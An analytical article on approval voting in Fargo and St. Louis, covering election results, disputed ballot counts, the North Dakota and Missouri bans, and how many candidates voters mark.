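
The first approval election, on June 9, 2020, took place by mail because of the pandemic. Seven candidates ran for two seats. Strand won with 10,393 approvals and Preston with 9,893. Grindberg, who had helped start the task force, finished third, about 700 votes behind Preston.

Campaigners announced that both winners had passed 50 percent, and FiveThirtyEight, Ballotpedia and a peer-reviewed article repeated the claim. It was based on a count of 18,805 ballots, which H21 reports the city auditor later described as preliminary. H21 added up the state's figures for Fargo's precincts and found 23,819 ballots, which puts the winners at 44 and 42 percent. The Center for Election Science has since corrected its account, Raleigh (2020), in *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election*.

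The corrected total may not be the last word either. Cass County's *Summary Results Report* (2020) covers two Fargo precincts in which voters marked 2.4 candidates per ballot. The 23,819 figure implies 1.8 for the whole city, and the discarded 18,805 implies 2.3. Perhaps those two precincts were unusual. It is also possible that H21's total takes in precincts that straddle the city boundary, where some voters had no city race to mark. The county's report could settle the question, because its total for the commission race in each precinct is exactly nine times the number of ballots. (Nine was the number of marks allowed, seven for the named candidates and two for write-ins.)

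In June 2022 Mayor Tim Mahoney, who had been unopposed the last time he ran, faced six challengers. He won with 9,755 approvals, twice as many as the runner-up, Preston. Fifteen candidates ran for two commission seats, and Denise Kolpack and Piepkorn won.

The number of ballots is again uncertain. Reform Fargo estimates 15,090, which gives Mahoney 65 percent. *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin 2022, revised by the Center for Election Science in 2024) gives averages that imply about 17,500 ballots in the mayor's race and 16,000 in the commission race, although both races were on the same ballot. With 17,500 ballots, Mahoney would still have 56 percent, so he is the only Fargo winner in this period whose approval majority doesn't depend on which count is used.

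In June 2024 seven candidates ran for two seats. KVRR's *Turnberg, Strand Win Seats on Fargo City Commission* (2024) reported that Michelle Turnberg, a former television news anchor, won with 6,850 votes and Strand with 6,579. Al Carlson, a former Republican leader of the state House, finished about 830 votes behind Strand. Preston, by then deputy mayor, came fourth and lost her seat. approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024) gives approval rates of 46.3 percent for Turnberg and 44.5 percent for Strand, based on another estimate of the ballot count, 14,781.

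### The veto of 2023 and the ban of 2025

In 2023, Ben Koppelman, a Republican state representative from neighbouring West Fargo, sponsored a bill to ban approval voting and ranked-choice voting. Opponents, including Voecks (2023) in *HB 1273*, told senators that the bill would override the votes of Fargo's citizens. It passed both chambers, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it in April, calling it a blatant infringement on local control. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not.

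Koppelman tried again in 2025 with House Bill 1297. The bill had narrower support in committee than in the final votes. The legislature's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) record a 5–5 tie on recommending it, with four members absent. Three minutes later one member switched sides and the recommendation passed. The full House passed the bill 75 to 16. In the Senate committee, an amendment to exempt cities with home rule charters, which let them run their own elections, failed on a 3–3 vote. Kelly Armstrong, by then governor, signed the ban on April 16, 2025, saying the state needed a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand voter experience".

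The best argument for the bill was uniformity. Michael Howe, the secretary of state, oversees elections in 53 counties that use the same equipment and procedures. He told senators that if one city adopted approval voting and a county adopted ranked-choice voting, the machines could not count both on one ballot alongside ordinary state races, and voters would need separate ballots. But he conceded that Fargo's supporters were right about their own city, saying, "It alone has not created any administration problems." The problem he described depended on ranked-choice voting, which nobody in North Dakota was using. The League of Cities suggested exempting only Fargo, which would have met Howe's concern about other places following its lead. The amendment that failed was broader and would have let every home rule city choose.

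Opponents of the ban also pointed out that local elections already differ. Some cities elect their councils by ward, others elect them citywide, and Wahpeton does both. That is a fair answer to the idea that voters can't cope with variety, though counting machines handle a different number of seats or a different map more easily than a different way of counting.

The evidence of confusion was thin. Doug Sharbono, a Fargo resident who had canvassed in 2022, described "mass confusion" and said many people had spoiled their votes in other races by marking too many names. This is plausible, since the same ballot included both approval races and ordinary ones. In 2020, though, no single-seat race had more than seven overvotes in either of the two precincts mentioned above, which had 2,592 ballots between them. Sharbono was writing about a later year, and two precincts can't represent the whole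 city. The city auditor said in 2022 that his office had received few calls about the method, and most respondents to a 2020 poll by the Center for Election Science called it easy.

Much of the other testimony for the ban concerned ranked-choice voting. Two advocacy groups described delays and discarded ballots in Alaska, Maine, New York and Minneapolis, but these problems don't bear on approval voting, which only adds up marks. Reform Fargo quotes Jim Kasper, the sponsor of a companion bill, telling a committee that Fargo had ranked-choice voting, so some legislators evidently confused the two methods.

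Koppelman's own objections were about representation. He said approval voting dilutes support for a voter's favourite, because an extra mark counts as much as the mark for the favourite. He also said it leaves candidates with two bad choices, telling supporters to mark only one name or avoiding clear positions for fear of losing second or third marks. The Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* reports that he told reporters the system favours "vanilla" candidates. This is the old "lowest common denominator" complaint about approval voting, though advocates promise the same effect as a benefit.

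Kolpack answered that the commissioners elected under approval voting held vocal political views from across the spectrum. Another resident, Paul Gleye, noted that the 2024 winners were a conservative and a liberal, and that a second liberal had lost. Those results count against a simple version of the claim, since a method that filtered out everyone with a clear position would be unlikely to elect that pair. But they don't show whether candidates blurred their positions to win, and in a two-seat race two opposed camps can each elect a candidate.

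Koppelman also complained that Fargo's method had no primary or runoff to narrow the field. He said plurality could be combined with a runoff if people wanted majority winners. His bill didn't add one, so the ban returned Fargo to a plurality system that also had no primary or runoff.

### The return to plurality in 2026

Mahoney did not run again in 2026, and five candidates sought the open mayor's office on June 9. Josh Boschee, a Democratic state senator, won with 10,103 of 21,627 votes (46.7 percent). Turnberg had 27.7 percent, Kolpack 15.2, Piepkorn 8.2 and Sekou Sirleaf 2.2, in the official counts that *North Dakota Election Results* reproduces. Turnberg, Kolpack and Piepkorn were all sitting commissioners who had won their last races under approval voting.

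In the commission race, eight candidates ran for two seats, and voters could again mark no more than two. Chad Peterson and Nikkie Gullickson won. Gehrig, who won in 2015 with 22 percent of the vote, fell 511 votes short of returning to the commission. The county certified the results on June 22 (Nelson, 2026, *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified*).

The table covers the commission races since 2015 and the mayoral races of 2022 and 2026. It lists the winners of two-seat races in order of finish.

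| Race | Rule | Candidates | Winners | Votes | Share of marks (%) | Share of ballots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 commission, 1 seat | Plurality | 6 | Gehrig | 3,181 | 22 | 22 |
| 2016 commission, 2 seats | Plurality | 11 | Grindberg, Strand | 5,131; 4,744 | 16; 15 | 30; 28 |
| 2018 commission, 2 seats | Plurality | 9 | Gehrig, Piepkorn | 3,998; 3,683 | 18; 16.5 | 33; 30 |
| 2020 commission, 2 seats | Approval | 7 | Strand, Preston | 10,393; 9,893 | 24; 23 | 44; 42 |
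| 2022 mayor | Approval | 7 | Mahoney | 9,755 | 41 | 65 |
| 2022 commission, 2 seats | Approval | 15 | Kolpack, Piepkorn | about 6,440; 5,850 | 14; 13 | 43; 39 |
| 2024 commission, 2 seats | Approval | 7 | Turnberg, Strand | 6,850; 6,579 | 21; 20 | 46; 44.5 |
| 2026 mayor | Plurality | 5 | Boschee | 10,103 | 47 | 47 |
| 2026 commission, 2 seats | Plurality | 8 | Peterson, Gullickson | 6,694; 6,512 | 18; 17 | 31; 30 |

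The vote counts are official, except for the 2022 commission figures, which are calculated from the winners' percentages. The last column is less reliable because officials never published a ballot total for the city races. It is based on Reform Fargo's totals through 2018 and for 2022 and 2024, H21's total for 2020, and the number of people who voted for mayor for 2026.

### Shares of marks and shares of ballots

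The winners' percentages from 2018 and 2024 are not directly comparable. In 2018 each voter could mark up to two candidates, and the winners' 18 and 16.5 percent are shares of all marks cast. The 2024 winners' 46 and 44.5 percent are shares of ballots. News reports of the 2025 ban, including the Marshall Independent's, put these figures side by side, which makes it look as if approval voting raised the winners' support by 28 points.

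A candidate's share of ballots is their share of marks multiplied by the average number of marks per ballot. In the 2026 commission race, Peterson's 6,694 votes were 17.6 percent of the 37,942 marks. If we take the 21,627 people who voted for mayor as the electorate, they made about 1.75 marks each, so about 31 percent of voters marked Peterson. The true figure may be slightly lower, because some people probably voted but skipped the mayor's race. KFGO gave him 32 percent on election night, so the same result has circulated as both 32 percent and 17.6 percent.

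The leading candidate's share of marks rose from 18 percent in 2018 to 21 percent in 2024, the figure in KVRR's *Statewide North Dakota Primary Election Turnout Just 20%*. The share of ballots rose from about 33 percent to 46 percent, but that 13-point gain may be a little low. Raleigh's 2018 average of 1.6 marks per ballot would imply about 13,900 ballots instead of Reform Fargo's 12,184, which would put the 2018 winners at 29 and 26 percent and the gain at about 18 points. The gain would be smaller if the estimated ballot count for 2024 is too low, as the first count for 2020 apparently was.

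Sharbono, an opponent of approval voting, told legislators that 13.86 and 12.58 percent of Fargo's voters had elected the two commissioners in 2022, and called this pathetic. Those percentages are shares of the 46,462 marks on the ballots, and each voter could mark several candidates. The share of voters who approved each winner was about three times as large.

### Whether the method changed who won

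Even the corrected gain is partly arithmetic, because letting voters mark a third and a fourth name lowers nobody's total and raises the winners' share of ballots whether or not they are better choices. The number of candidates dividing the marks also matters, and it fell from nine in 2018 to seven in 2024. The higher percentages mean that a larger share of voters marked the commissioners who governed them, but not that approval voting changed who won or that voters would have been less content with the winners under plurality.

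To find that out, researchers would need the voters' rankings, or a second ballot from the same people, as in the 1985 TIMS trial. The published returns give only totals, which allow some guesses. Mahoney had twice as many approvals as anybody else in 2022 and would very probably have won under plurality. In 2020 and 2024, the gap between second and third place was 700 votes in one year and 830 in the other. A limit of two marks per ballot might have changed who took the second seat, but the totals don't show whom it would have helped.

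In the 2026 mayoral race, held under plurality, more than half of voters chose someone other than Boschee, which can raise suspicions of vote splitting, but he finished 19 points ahead. To beat him head to head, Turnberg would have needed about 87 percent of the people who voted for neither of them, and Kolpack would have needed about 91 percent of the people who voted for neither her nor Boschee. Unless many voters had abandoned their real favourite beforehand, Boschee was the Condorcet winner, and approval voting would most likely have elected him too. Approval voting is more likely to have changed the result of the 2026 commission race, since Gehrig was only 511 votes behind and four losing candidates had more than 4,800 votes each.

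Approval voting worked in Fargo without administrative trouble. In at least one race, the 2022 mayoral election, it showed that a clear majority supported a winner who would otherwise have had only a plurality. It did not demonstrably rescue a candidate from vote splitting or elect the wrong candidate in any Fargo election.

### Turnout, candidates and campaigns

Brams and Fishburn predicted that approval voting would raise turnout, but there is no sign of this in Fargo. The table's largest vote counts came in 2020, when the ballots went out by mail, and in 2026, under plurality, when the mayor's office was open and a sales tax was on the ballot. Statewide turnout varies widely between June elections, so Fargo's share of the state's ballots is a better guide. That share was about 15 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2022, based on official totals from the North Dakota Secretary of State's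 *2020 Primary Election Results* (2020) and *2022 Primary Election Results* (2022), and about 12 percent in 2024. In 2026 the number of people who voted for mayor in Fargo equalled nearly 19 percent of the number who voted on that day's statewide constitutional measure. Approval voting may have had a small effect that the mail ballots and the open seat conceal, but these figures provide no evidence that it raised turnout.

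Advocates have put more weight on the number of candidates. In 2022 seven people ran for mayor, one more than the previous high, and fifteen ran for commission, well above any earlier race. Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*, takes the mayoral field as confirmation that approval voting draws people into races. But slides from the City of Fargo show that the commission field was already growing under plurality. Each commission race from 2002 to 2015 had between four and seven candidates, then eleven ran in 2016 and nine in 2018. The three approval elections had seven, fifteen and seven, and the 2026 race had eight. Without 2022, the approval elections show no increase. That year one of the two seats was open, and the entry fee was only $100, though the fee wasn't new.

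Smith also sees the 2022 mayoral race as support for the idea that approval voting weakens the influence of money, because candidates no longer have to spend money to look able to win. Shannon Roers Jones raised almost $121,000, about four times as much as Mahoney, and came third with approvals from a quarter of the voters. But well-known incumbents commonly beat better-funded challengers under any voting rule, so this race is weak evidence.

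The evidence on campaign tone is anecdotal, and nobody appears to have measured tone before and after the change. Kolpack told legislators that in 2022 she asked people who liked something about her to add her to their list. Limke noticed canvassers handing out information on more than one candidate, and saw "definitely more collaboration". Both favoured the method. But Smith quotes Mahoney as saying during the same campaign that probably every candidate told supporters to vote once, and Roers Jones as saying she would advise hers to mark only her. Candidates can ask for a place on everyone's list and still want their own supporters to list nobody else, roughly as the incentives in the Burr dilemma would suggest.

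## St. Louis, Missouri, since 2020

Missouri voters banned approval voting in November 2024, five months before North Dakota did, but the ban exempts St. Louis. Unlike Fargo, St. Louis uses approval ballots to pick two finalists in March, who then meet in an April runoff. Cast vote records from the 2025 primary make it possible to check whether the same two candidates would have advanced under plurality voting.

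### The 2017 primary

St. Louis is so Democratic that the winner of the party's March primary used to be virtually certain to become mayor. Lyda Krewson, a white alderwoman, won the 2017 primary with 32 percent of the vote. According to MCI Maps' *"Approval Voting" in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* (2021), Tishaura Jones, the city treasurer, had 30 percent and Lewis Reed, president of the Board of Aldermen (the city council), had 18. Jones, Reed and two other officeholders in the race, Antonio French and Jeffrey Boyd, are Black.

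The Center for Election Science's *Smashing the Delmar Divide* takes its title from the boulevard that separates the mostly Black north side from the mostly white south side. It says that 68 percent of voters chose Black candidates in 2017 and Krewson won anyway. That figure includes everyone who didn't vote for Krewson, some of whom may have preferred her to Jones. In a head-to-head contest with Krewson, Jones would have needed only about 53 percent of the people who had voted for neither of them, so vote splitting may well have caused her loss.

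Many people also suspected that the splitting was deliberate. The Center for Election Science describes decades of rumours that white politicians recruited extra Black candidates as "stalking horses". Rasheen Aldridge, an alderman who backed the reform, told The Beacon (2024) that interest groups used to encourage people to run in order to split the vote, and that this no longer works. A planted candidate takes no votes from a rival whose supporters mark both names, but the tactic can still work on voters who mark only one, as two-thirds of mayoral voters did in 2025.

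### Proposition D and its two rounds

In 2020 a local group, STL Approves, submitted 20,026 signatures for a ballot measure, about twice the number it needed. The Board of Aldermen did not enact the proposal, so it went to voters that November as Proposition D. It passed by 87,369 votes to 40,833, or 68 percent, according to the certified count in Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)*. The measure applies to elections for mayor, comptroller, president of the Board of Aldermen and alderman. All candidates for an office appear on one non-partisan ballot in March, and the City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 71410* (2020) lets voters choose as many as they wish. The top two advance to an April election, in which each voter chooses one.

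The runoff protects against a weak approval winner. In the 100-voter example, C won when A's and B's supporters all bullet voted. Under the St. Louis rules, C would face B, who finished second, in the April runoff, and B would win 60 to 40. If the same people vote in both rounds, a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head can't be elected, and a Condorcet winner will be elected if they finish first or second in March.

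But two similar candidates can both advance. When A's and B's supporters cooperate, A and B take both places, and C's 40 supporters have no candidate of their own in April, though their votes decide that B beats A. This gives an organised camp a reason to run two candidates, which it wouldn't have under single-round approval voting. Suppose 55 of 100 March voters approve both A and B, and the other 45 approve only C. If enough additional C supporters voted in April, C could beat either A or B, but C is no longer on the ballot. In St. Louis the April electorate was about 31 percent larger than the March one in 2021 and 43 percent larger in 2025, so this isn't a remote possibility.

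The African American Aldermanic Caucus opposed Proposition D, saying the method would remove genuine choices between two leading candidates and "manufacture a faux majority" by casting aside ballots that didn't include the finalists. The second complaint fits ranked-choice voting, which the caucus mentioned by name, better than it fits St. Louis, where everybody can vote again in April. But the caucus had a point about majorities, because a two-candidate runoff nearly always produces one, so a runoff winner's 52 or 64 percent isn't comparable with Krewson's 32 percent.

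### The two mayoral elections

Krewson did not run again in 2021. Four people competed in the first approval primary, and two of them met again four years later.

| Year | Candidate | Approvals in March | Approval rate (%) | Votes in April | Share in April (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tishaura Jones | 25,388 | 57 | 30,166 | 51.7 |
| 2021 | Cara Spencer | 20,659 | 46 | 27,865 | 47.8 |
| 2021 | Lewis Reed | 17,186 | 39 | | |
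| 2021 | Andrew Jones | 6,428 | 14 | | |
| 2025 | Cara Spencer | 23,826 | 68 | 32,162 | 64.1 |
| 2025 | Tishaura Jones | 11,612 | 33 | 17,974 | 35.8 |
| 2025 | Michael Butler | 8,701 | 25 | | |
| 2025 | Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 14 | | |

The vote counts come from Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. That page gives Tishaura Jones 36.4 percent in the 2021 primary and 33.2 percent in 2025, but the figures aren't comparable because the first is her share of all approvals cast and the second is her share of ballots. The Center for Election Science puts her 2021 approval rate at 57 percent, which implies about 44,500 ballots. The other 2021 rates in the table are calculated from that total. Measured as a share of ballots, her support fell 24 points from 2021 to 2025.

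The Center for Election Science calls Jones the "clear consensus winner" of 2021, with support that crossed the old dividing line. She led in most wards in March and fell below 30 percent in only two of the white southern wards. But the runoff was close, and MCI Maps found it heavily polarised by race, with Jones dominant in the north and Spencer much stronger in the south. Jones's 57 percent approval in March included any voters who approved of her but preferred Spencer. Reed had the most evenly spread support of the three leading candidates and finished third.

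The 2021 primary is also the one in which approval ballots are most likely to have changed who advanced. Reed finished 3,473 approvals behind Spencer, and voters cast about 25,000 approvals beyond their first. These extra approvals came mostly from the whiter wards, where Spencer was strong. If more of her supporters than his also approved someone else, a plurality ballot could have put Reed in the runoff with Jones instead. The City of St. Louis' *Past Election Results* lists only city, ward and precinct totals for that primary, which don't show which approvals came from the same ballot.

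By 2025 Jones was an unpopular incumbent. A January storm had left streets under ice and snow for nearly three weeks, and her opponents criticized the city's basic services. In February, Jones and Michael Butler, the recorder of deeds, endorsed each other as a second choice (St. Louis Public Radio, 2025), but most of their supporters did not mark both. According to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor*, which tabulates the cast vote records, 20 percent of Jones's supporters also marked Butler, and 27 percent of Butler's also marked Jones, while 61 percent of Butler's marked Spencer.

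If the pact had worked fully and all of Jones's and Butler's supporters had marked both, the two would have tied at about 18,000 approvals, still behind Spencer. If only Jones's supporters had kept the bargain, Butler would have eliminated Jones, the mayor. This is the Burr dilemma in a contest for second place instead of first.

### Whether plurality would have advanced the same pairs

As with the IEEE's 1988 ballots, the records put limits on each candidate's vote under plurality. If each voter chose someone they had approved, a candidate's vote would be between the number of people who approved only that candidate and the candidate's total approvals. The lower limits below are calculated from approval.vote's rounded percentages.

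| Race in March 2025 | Candidate | Marked alone | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Cara Spencer | 14,580 | 23,826 |
| | Tishaura Jones | 6,735 | 11,612 |
| | Michael Butler | 1,357 | 8,701 |
| | Andrew Jones | 806 | 4,769 |
| Comptroller | Donna Baringer | 11,230 | 16,689 |
| | Darlene Green | 12,250 | 16,157 |
| | Celeste Metcalf | 3,380 | 8,557 |
| Alderman, Ward 3 | Shane Cohn | 663 | 921 |
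| | Dallas Adams | 388 | 694 |
| | Inez Bordeaux | 201 | 450 |

Under plurality, Spencer would certainly have come first, because the fewest votes she could have received is more than the most any other candidate could have. Butler could have come second only in extreme circumstances. Even if everyone who marked Jones and another candidate had voted for someone other than Jones, he would have needed the votes of 73 percent of those who marked him and another candidate. If 41 percent of those Jones voters had stayed with her, he could not have caught her. Plurality would therefore almost certainly have produced the same rematch.

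The ballots also show that Spencer was the Condorcet winner among March voters, assuming that nobody left out a candidate they liked better than one they marked. Of the 34,945 ballots, about 20,700 marked her but not Tishaura Jones, 18,560 marked her but not Butler, and 20,630 marked her but not Andrew Jones, each more than half. Spencer also won in April, though Tishaura Jones did somewhat better against her in that larger electorate than on the March ballots.

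It's less clear that Jones was the second-strongest candidate. About 9,270 people marked her and not Butler, and 6,360 did the reverse. The other 19,300 marked both or neither, and most of them marked only Spencer. Butler would have beaten Jones one to one if 58 percent of that group preferred him, which is quite possible when so many people were voting against the mayor. Ballots marked only for Spencer don't show which of the two the voter preferred. The records also don't show who would have run under plurality, or how many of Butler's supporters would have abandoned him because they thought he couldn't win.

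In the comptroller's race the same two candidates would definitely have advanced, since Metcalf's 8,557 approvals are fewer than either rival's single-mark ballots. The order might have been different, however. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* shows that Baringer's narrow lead over Green, the incumbent, depended on people who had also marked Metcalf. If half of those people had stayed with Metcalf under plurality, Green would have led by about 250 votes. If all of them had left Metcalf, Baringer would have led by about 500. (Both figures suppose that people who marked Baringer and Green would have divided evenly.)

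Finishing first in the primary matters little when two candidates advance, but under the old rules the leader of a Democratic primary was nearly assured of the office. Baringer beat Green in the runoff by 51.5 percent to 48.5 percent, according to the certified results in Ballotpedia's *City elections in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. Green might have kept her job if the two had faced each other in an old-style primary. The runoff, rather than approval voting, would account for that difference, because plurality ballots followed by the same runoff would have produced the same two finalists and presumably the same winner.

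Ward 3 is the least certain of the three. Based on approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Alderman*, Bordeaux could have overtaken Adams for second place under plurality only if three-quarters of the voters who approved her and someone else had chosen her, and everyone who approved Adams and someone else had chosen another candidate. In Ward 11, Laura Keys had 743 approvals, Rebecca McCloud 421 and Melinda Long 140, so plurality would very probably have advanced Keys and McCloud too. Five other wards had no primary because no more than two candidates had filed in each.

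None of these 2025 races clearly shows approval ballots changing who advanced. Candidates who expect voters to approve more than one candidate may still campaign differently, or run when they otherwise would not have, but the records do not show whether either happened.

### Race, geography and turnout

A ward-level analysis by MCI Maps found that Proposition D did best in the whiter wards in 2020, while many heavily Black wards narrowly opposed it. The next spring, voters in Black wards were much more likely to vote for only one candidate. Ward totals can't establish why, or whether Black and white residents of the same ward voted differently.

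When one group of voters approves only its favourite, other voters have more say over who takes the second place in the runoff. Marking only one candidate did the north side little harm in 2021 because its favourite, Jones, finished first. A favourite with weaker support elsewhere could have missed the runoff for lack of second approvals.

Unequal turnout then nearly reversed the result. Turnout in many white wards was one and a half to two times as high as in the northern wards that Jones dominated, and she won by only 2,301 votes. Neither the approval ballot nor the runoff addresses unequal turnout.

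Reformers had hoped for more voters. In the League of Women Voters' account of the victory, Benjamin Singer of the campaign group Show Me Integrity promised a public education effort to "ensure record turnout". About 58,450 people voted for mayor in April 2017, when the general election was a formality. In 2021, when the contest was real, 58,350 voted, and in 2025, 50,137 did. Turnout might have been higher in a different year, but these totals show no sign that the new system increased it.

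### Proposition R

Voters had passed Proposition D as an ordinance, so the Board of Aldermen could have repealed it without a public vote. The Center for Election Science says the board threatened to do so. Supporters responded with Proposition R, an amendment to the city charter. It passed on April 5, 2022, with 69 percent of the vote, above the 60 percent it needed.

Proposition R requires the Board of Aldermen to put any change of voting method to a public vote, according to Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition R, Redistricting Commission*. The Center for Election Science writes that this put approval voting into the charter "forever", but a majority of voters can still repeal it. The vote on Proposition R wasn't a clear measure of support for approval voting, because the proposition also moved the drawing of ward maps from the aldermen to a citizens' commission and added rules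 on conflicts of interest. St. Louis Public Radio's *St. Louis voters put city ward redistricting in residents’ hands* (2022) led with the maps.

The campaign for Proposition R raised $135,369, including $62,320 from the Center for Election Science. The opposing committee raised about $3,000, mostly from the city's Republican Party. The opponents included Reed, then still president of the board, who had been eliminated in the first approval primary a year earlier.

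Only about 19,300 people voted on Proposition R, compared with 128,000 on Proposition D. That June the board member Sharon Tyus sponsored the City of St. Louis' *Resolution Number 40 In Session 2022-2023* (2022), which called for hearings on Proposition R because less than 8 percent of registered voters had taken part. The share was probably nearer 10 percent, since the petition had required 20,141 signatures, equal to 10 percent of registered voters, but the complaint about low turnout was fair.

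### Missouri's Amendment 7

On November 5, 2024, Missourians approved constitutional Amendment 7 with 68 percent of the vote. Its first ballot clause restricted voting to American citizens, which state law already did. According to *Voters to decide on ranked-choice voting, non-citizen voting questions* (Kern, 2024), Travis Crum, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued that the amendment used a hot-button issue to "ram through" limits on local governments. Its sponsor, State Senator Ben Brown, said it would restore confidence in elections. Because citizenship and voting methods shared one ballot line, the result is weak evidence of what Missourians think of voting methods.

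The ballot wording was misleading about approval voting in particular. It described limiting voters to "a single vote per candidate or issue", and a single vote per candidate is exactly what approval voting allows. The text that went into the constitution, which Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 7, Require Citizenship to Vote and Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting Amendment* reproduces, is stricter:

- Voters get as many votes for an office as there are seats to fill. That rules out approval voting.
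- No ballot may result in a ranking of the candidates, which rules out ranked-choice voting.
- The candidate with the most votes in a party's primary is that party's only candidate in the general election, and the candidate with the most votes there wins.

Score voting and STAR voting are not mentioned. Both would probably fall under the first rule if a court treated a score as a vote, and STAR's automatic runoff looks much like a ranking.

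The exemption covers non-partisan municipal elections in any city that, on the day of the vote, had an ordinance letting people cast more than one vote for an issue or candidate. A parallel clause protects cities whose preliminary elections advance more than one candidate. St. Louis, the largest user of approval voting, qualifies under both. No other Missouri city can now adopt the method without another constitutional amendment.

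The exemption is broader than it needed to be for St. Louis. It lifts the whole subsection, including the ban on ranking, and the city qualifies if it had its ordinance on November 5, 2024, even if it later repeals it. Read literally, this would let St. Louis switch to ranked-choice voting for its municipal elections, or drop approval voting and return to it later. A court might read the clause more narrowly.

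### Offices outside the system

Proposition D did not change special elections for aldermen, because the charter has its own section on them and an ordinance can't override it. The sample ballot for a July 2022 special election in Ward 11 still carried a party label, according to Ballotpedia's *City elections in St. Louis, Missouri (2022)*. After Spencer became mayor, five candidates ran for her vacant Ward 8 seat in a single round in July 2025. Jami Cox Antwi won 54.9 percent of the 1,951 votes, so the lack of a second round did no harm, but the reform had set out to end crowded races decided in one round.

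The board has since moved to close this gap, voting 11 to 4 in February 2026 to ask voters for a charter amendment that would also use the top-two system in special aldermanic elections. The City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 54 Votes In Session 2025-2026* (2026) lists Tyus among those opposed. Spencer signed the City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106* (2026) on March 6, but the question was not on the city's ballot that August. The previous winter, the board had also updated the election code, adding procedures for ties, which an approval primary can produce for second place as easily as for first.

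St. Louis still holds party primaries for county offices such as recorder of deeds and collector of revenue. The City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 75 In Session 2024-2025* proposed approval voting for these offices, but the city's *Sample Ballot* (2026) for August 2026 listed four Democrats for recorder of deeds, with instructions to mark one. Amendment 7 exempts only non-partisan municipal elections, so the city would have to remove party labels from these races before it could use approval ballots in them.

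## How many candidates voters approve, and why

Two-thirds of voters in the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary marked only one name on a ballot that let them mark all four. Figures like this don't prove that approval voting turns back into plurality voting in practice, as its critics claim, because people who like only one candidate lose nothing by marking one name. Settling the question would require some idea of who marked only one name and why. Jack Nagel, the political scientist who named the Burr dilemma, gave a more careful warning before St. Louis adopted the method. In Penn Today's *Proposition D seeks to remake St. Louis elections*, he says that if voters think two or more candidates would do a good job but all mark only one, "the system collapses to the conventional voting".

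### Marks per ballot

| Election | Candidates | Places to fill | Marks per ballot | Marked one name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Association of America, 1987 | 5 | 1 | 1.3 | 79 |
| IEEE president-elect, 1988 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 61 |
| Dartmouth trustee, 2007 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 19–59 |
| Dartmouth student president, 2014 and 2016 | varied | 1 | – | over 80 |
| Independent Party of Oregon, 2016 | 7 | 1 | 1.4 | over 70 |
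| Fargo commission, 2020 | 7 | 2 | 1.8 or 2.3 | – |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1.4 or 1.6 | about 60 (poll) |
| Fargo commission, 2022 | 15 | 2 | 2.9 or 3.1 | – |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 7 | 2 | 2.2 | – |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 4 | 2 finalists | 1.6 | 44–72 |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 2 finalists | 1.4 | 67 |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 2 finalists | 1.2 | 80 |
| St. Louis Ward 3, 2025 | 3 | 2 finalists | 1.3 | 77 |
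| St. Louis Ward 11, 2025 | 3 | 2 finalists | 1.1 | about 87 |

The figures for the two societies are calculated from ballot counts that Brams, Fishburn and Nagel published. The Dartmouth trustee totals come from the Center for Election Science, the Oregon totals from FairVote's *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice*, and the 2025 St. Louis records from approval.vote. The 2021 St. Louis average is the 69,661 marks in Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2021)* divided by Smith's count of 44,571 voters. Where only totals exist, the last column shows the values consistent with them, assuming nobody marked every name. Some Fargo races have two averages because the ballot counts are disputed. For the 2022 mayoral race, approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) gives 1.6 and Hamlin's corrected article gives 1.37.

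The Center for Election Science told Colorado officials after a December 2020 meeting that voters mark more names when more candidates run. The table supports this only loosely. St. Louis voters marked 1.1 to 1.3 names per ballot with three candidates and 1.4 to 1.6 with four, but Oregon voters marked no more with seven candidates than St. Louis voters did with four.

The number of seats matters at least as much. Fargo's commission voters, who can mark two names under plurality, averaged 1.6 or 1.8 marks in 2018, depending on the ballot count, and about 1.75 in 2026. The 2022 commission race, with about three marks per ballot, is therefore clear evidence that many people marked more names than plurality allows, but the 2020 race may not be. The Center's letter to Colorado compared an average of 2.3 in 2020 with 1.8 in 2018 and reported a 28 percent increase. After correcting the ballot count,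 Raleigh compares 1.8 with 1.6. If 1.8 is right for both elections, there was no increase, although the two precincts with known ballot counts support the higher figure for 2020.

All of Fargo's averages also understate how many candidates voters in a race approved, because they include people who skipped that race. Reform Fargo explains that the county's equipment could not report how many people voted in a particular race.

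In one of those precincts, Cass County's returns list 1,386 ballots. Voters averaged 2.3 marks for the commission, where they could mark every candidate, 2.9 for the school board, where they could mark four of 13, and 1.4 for the park board, where they could mark two of three. They left nearly 30 percent of their available park board marks unused, so people don't always use all their marks under plurality rules either.

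### Who adds the second mark

The average number of approvals per ballot can't show whether approvals beyond a voter's first affected the result. Suppose there are 100 voters, X and Y are the front-runners, Z is well behind, and Z's supporters prefer Y to X.

| Who adds a second mark | X | Y | Z | Winner | Marked one name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 40 | 15 | X | 100 |
| Z's 15 supporters add Y | 45 | 55 | 15 | Y | 85 |
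| 15 of X's supporters add Z | 45 | 40 | 30 | X | 85 |

The last two rows have the same average, 1.15 marks, and the same share of single marks, but vote splitting elects X in only one of them. Marks for Y from six of Z's 15 supporters would have been enough to elect Y, which supports the Center's claim that a result can depend on extra marks from a tenth of voters.

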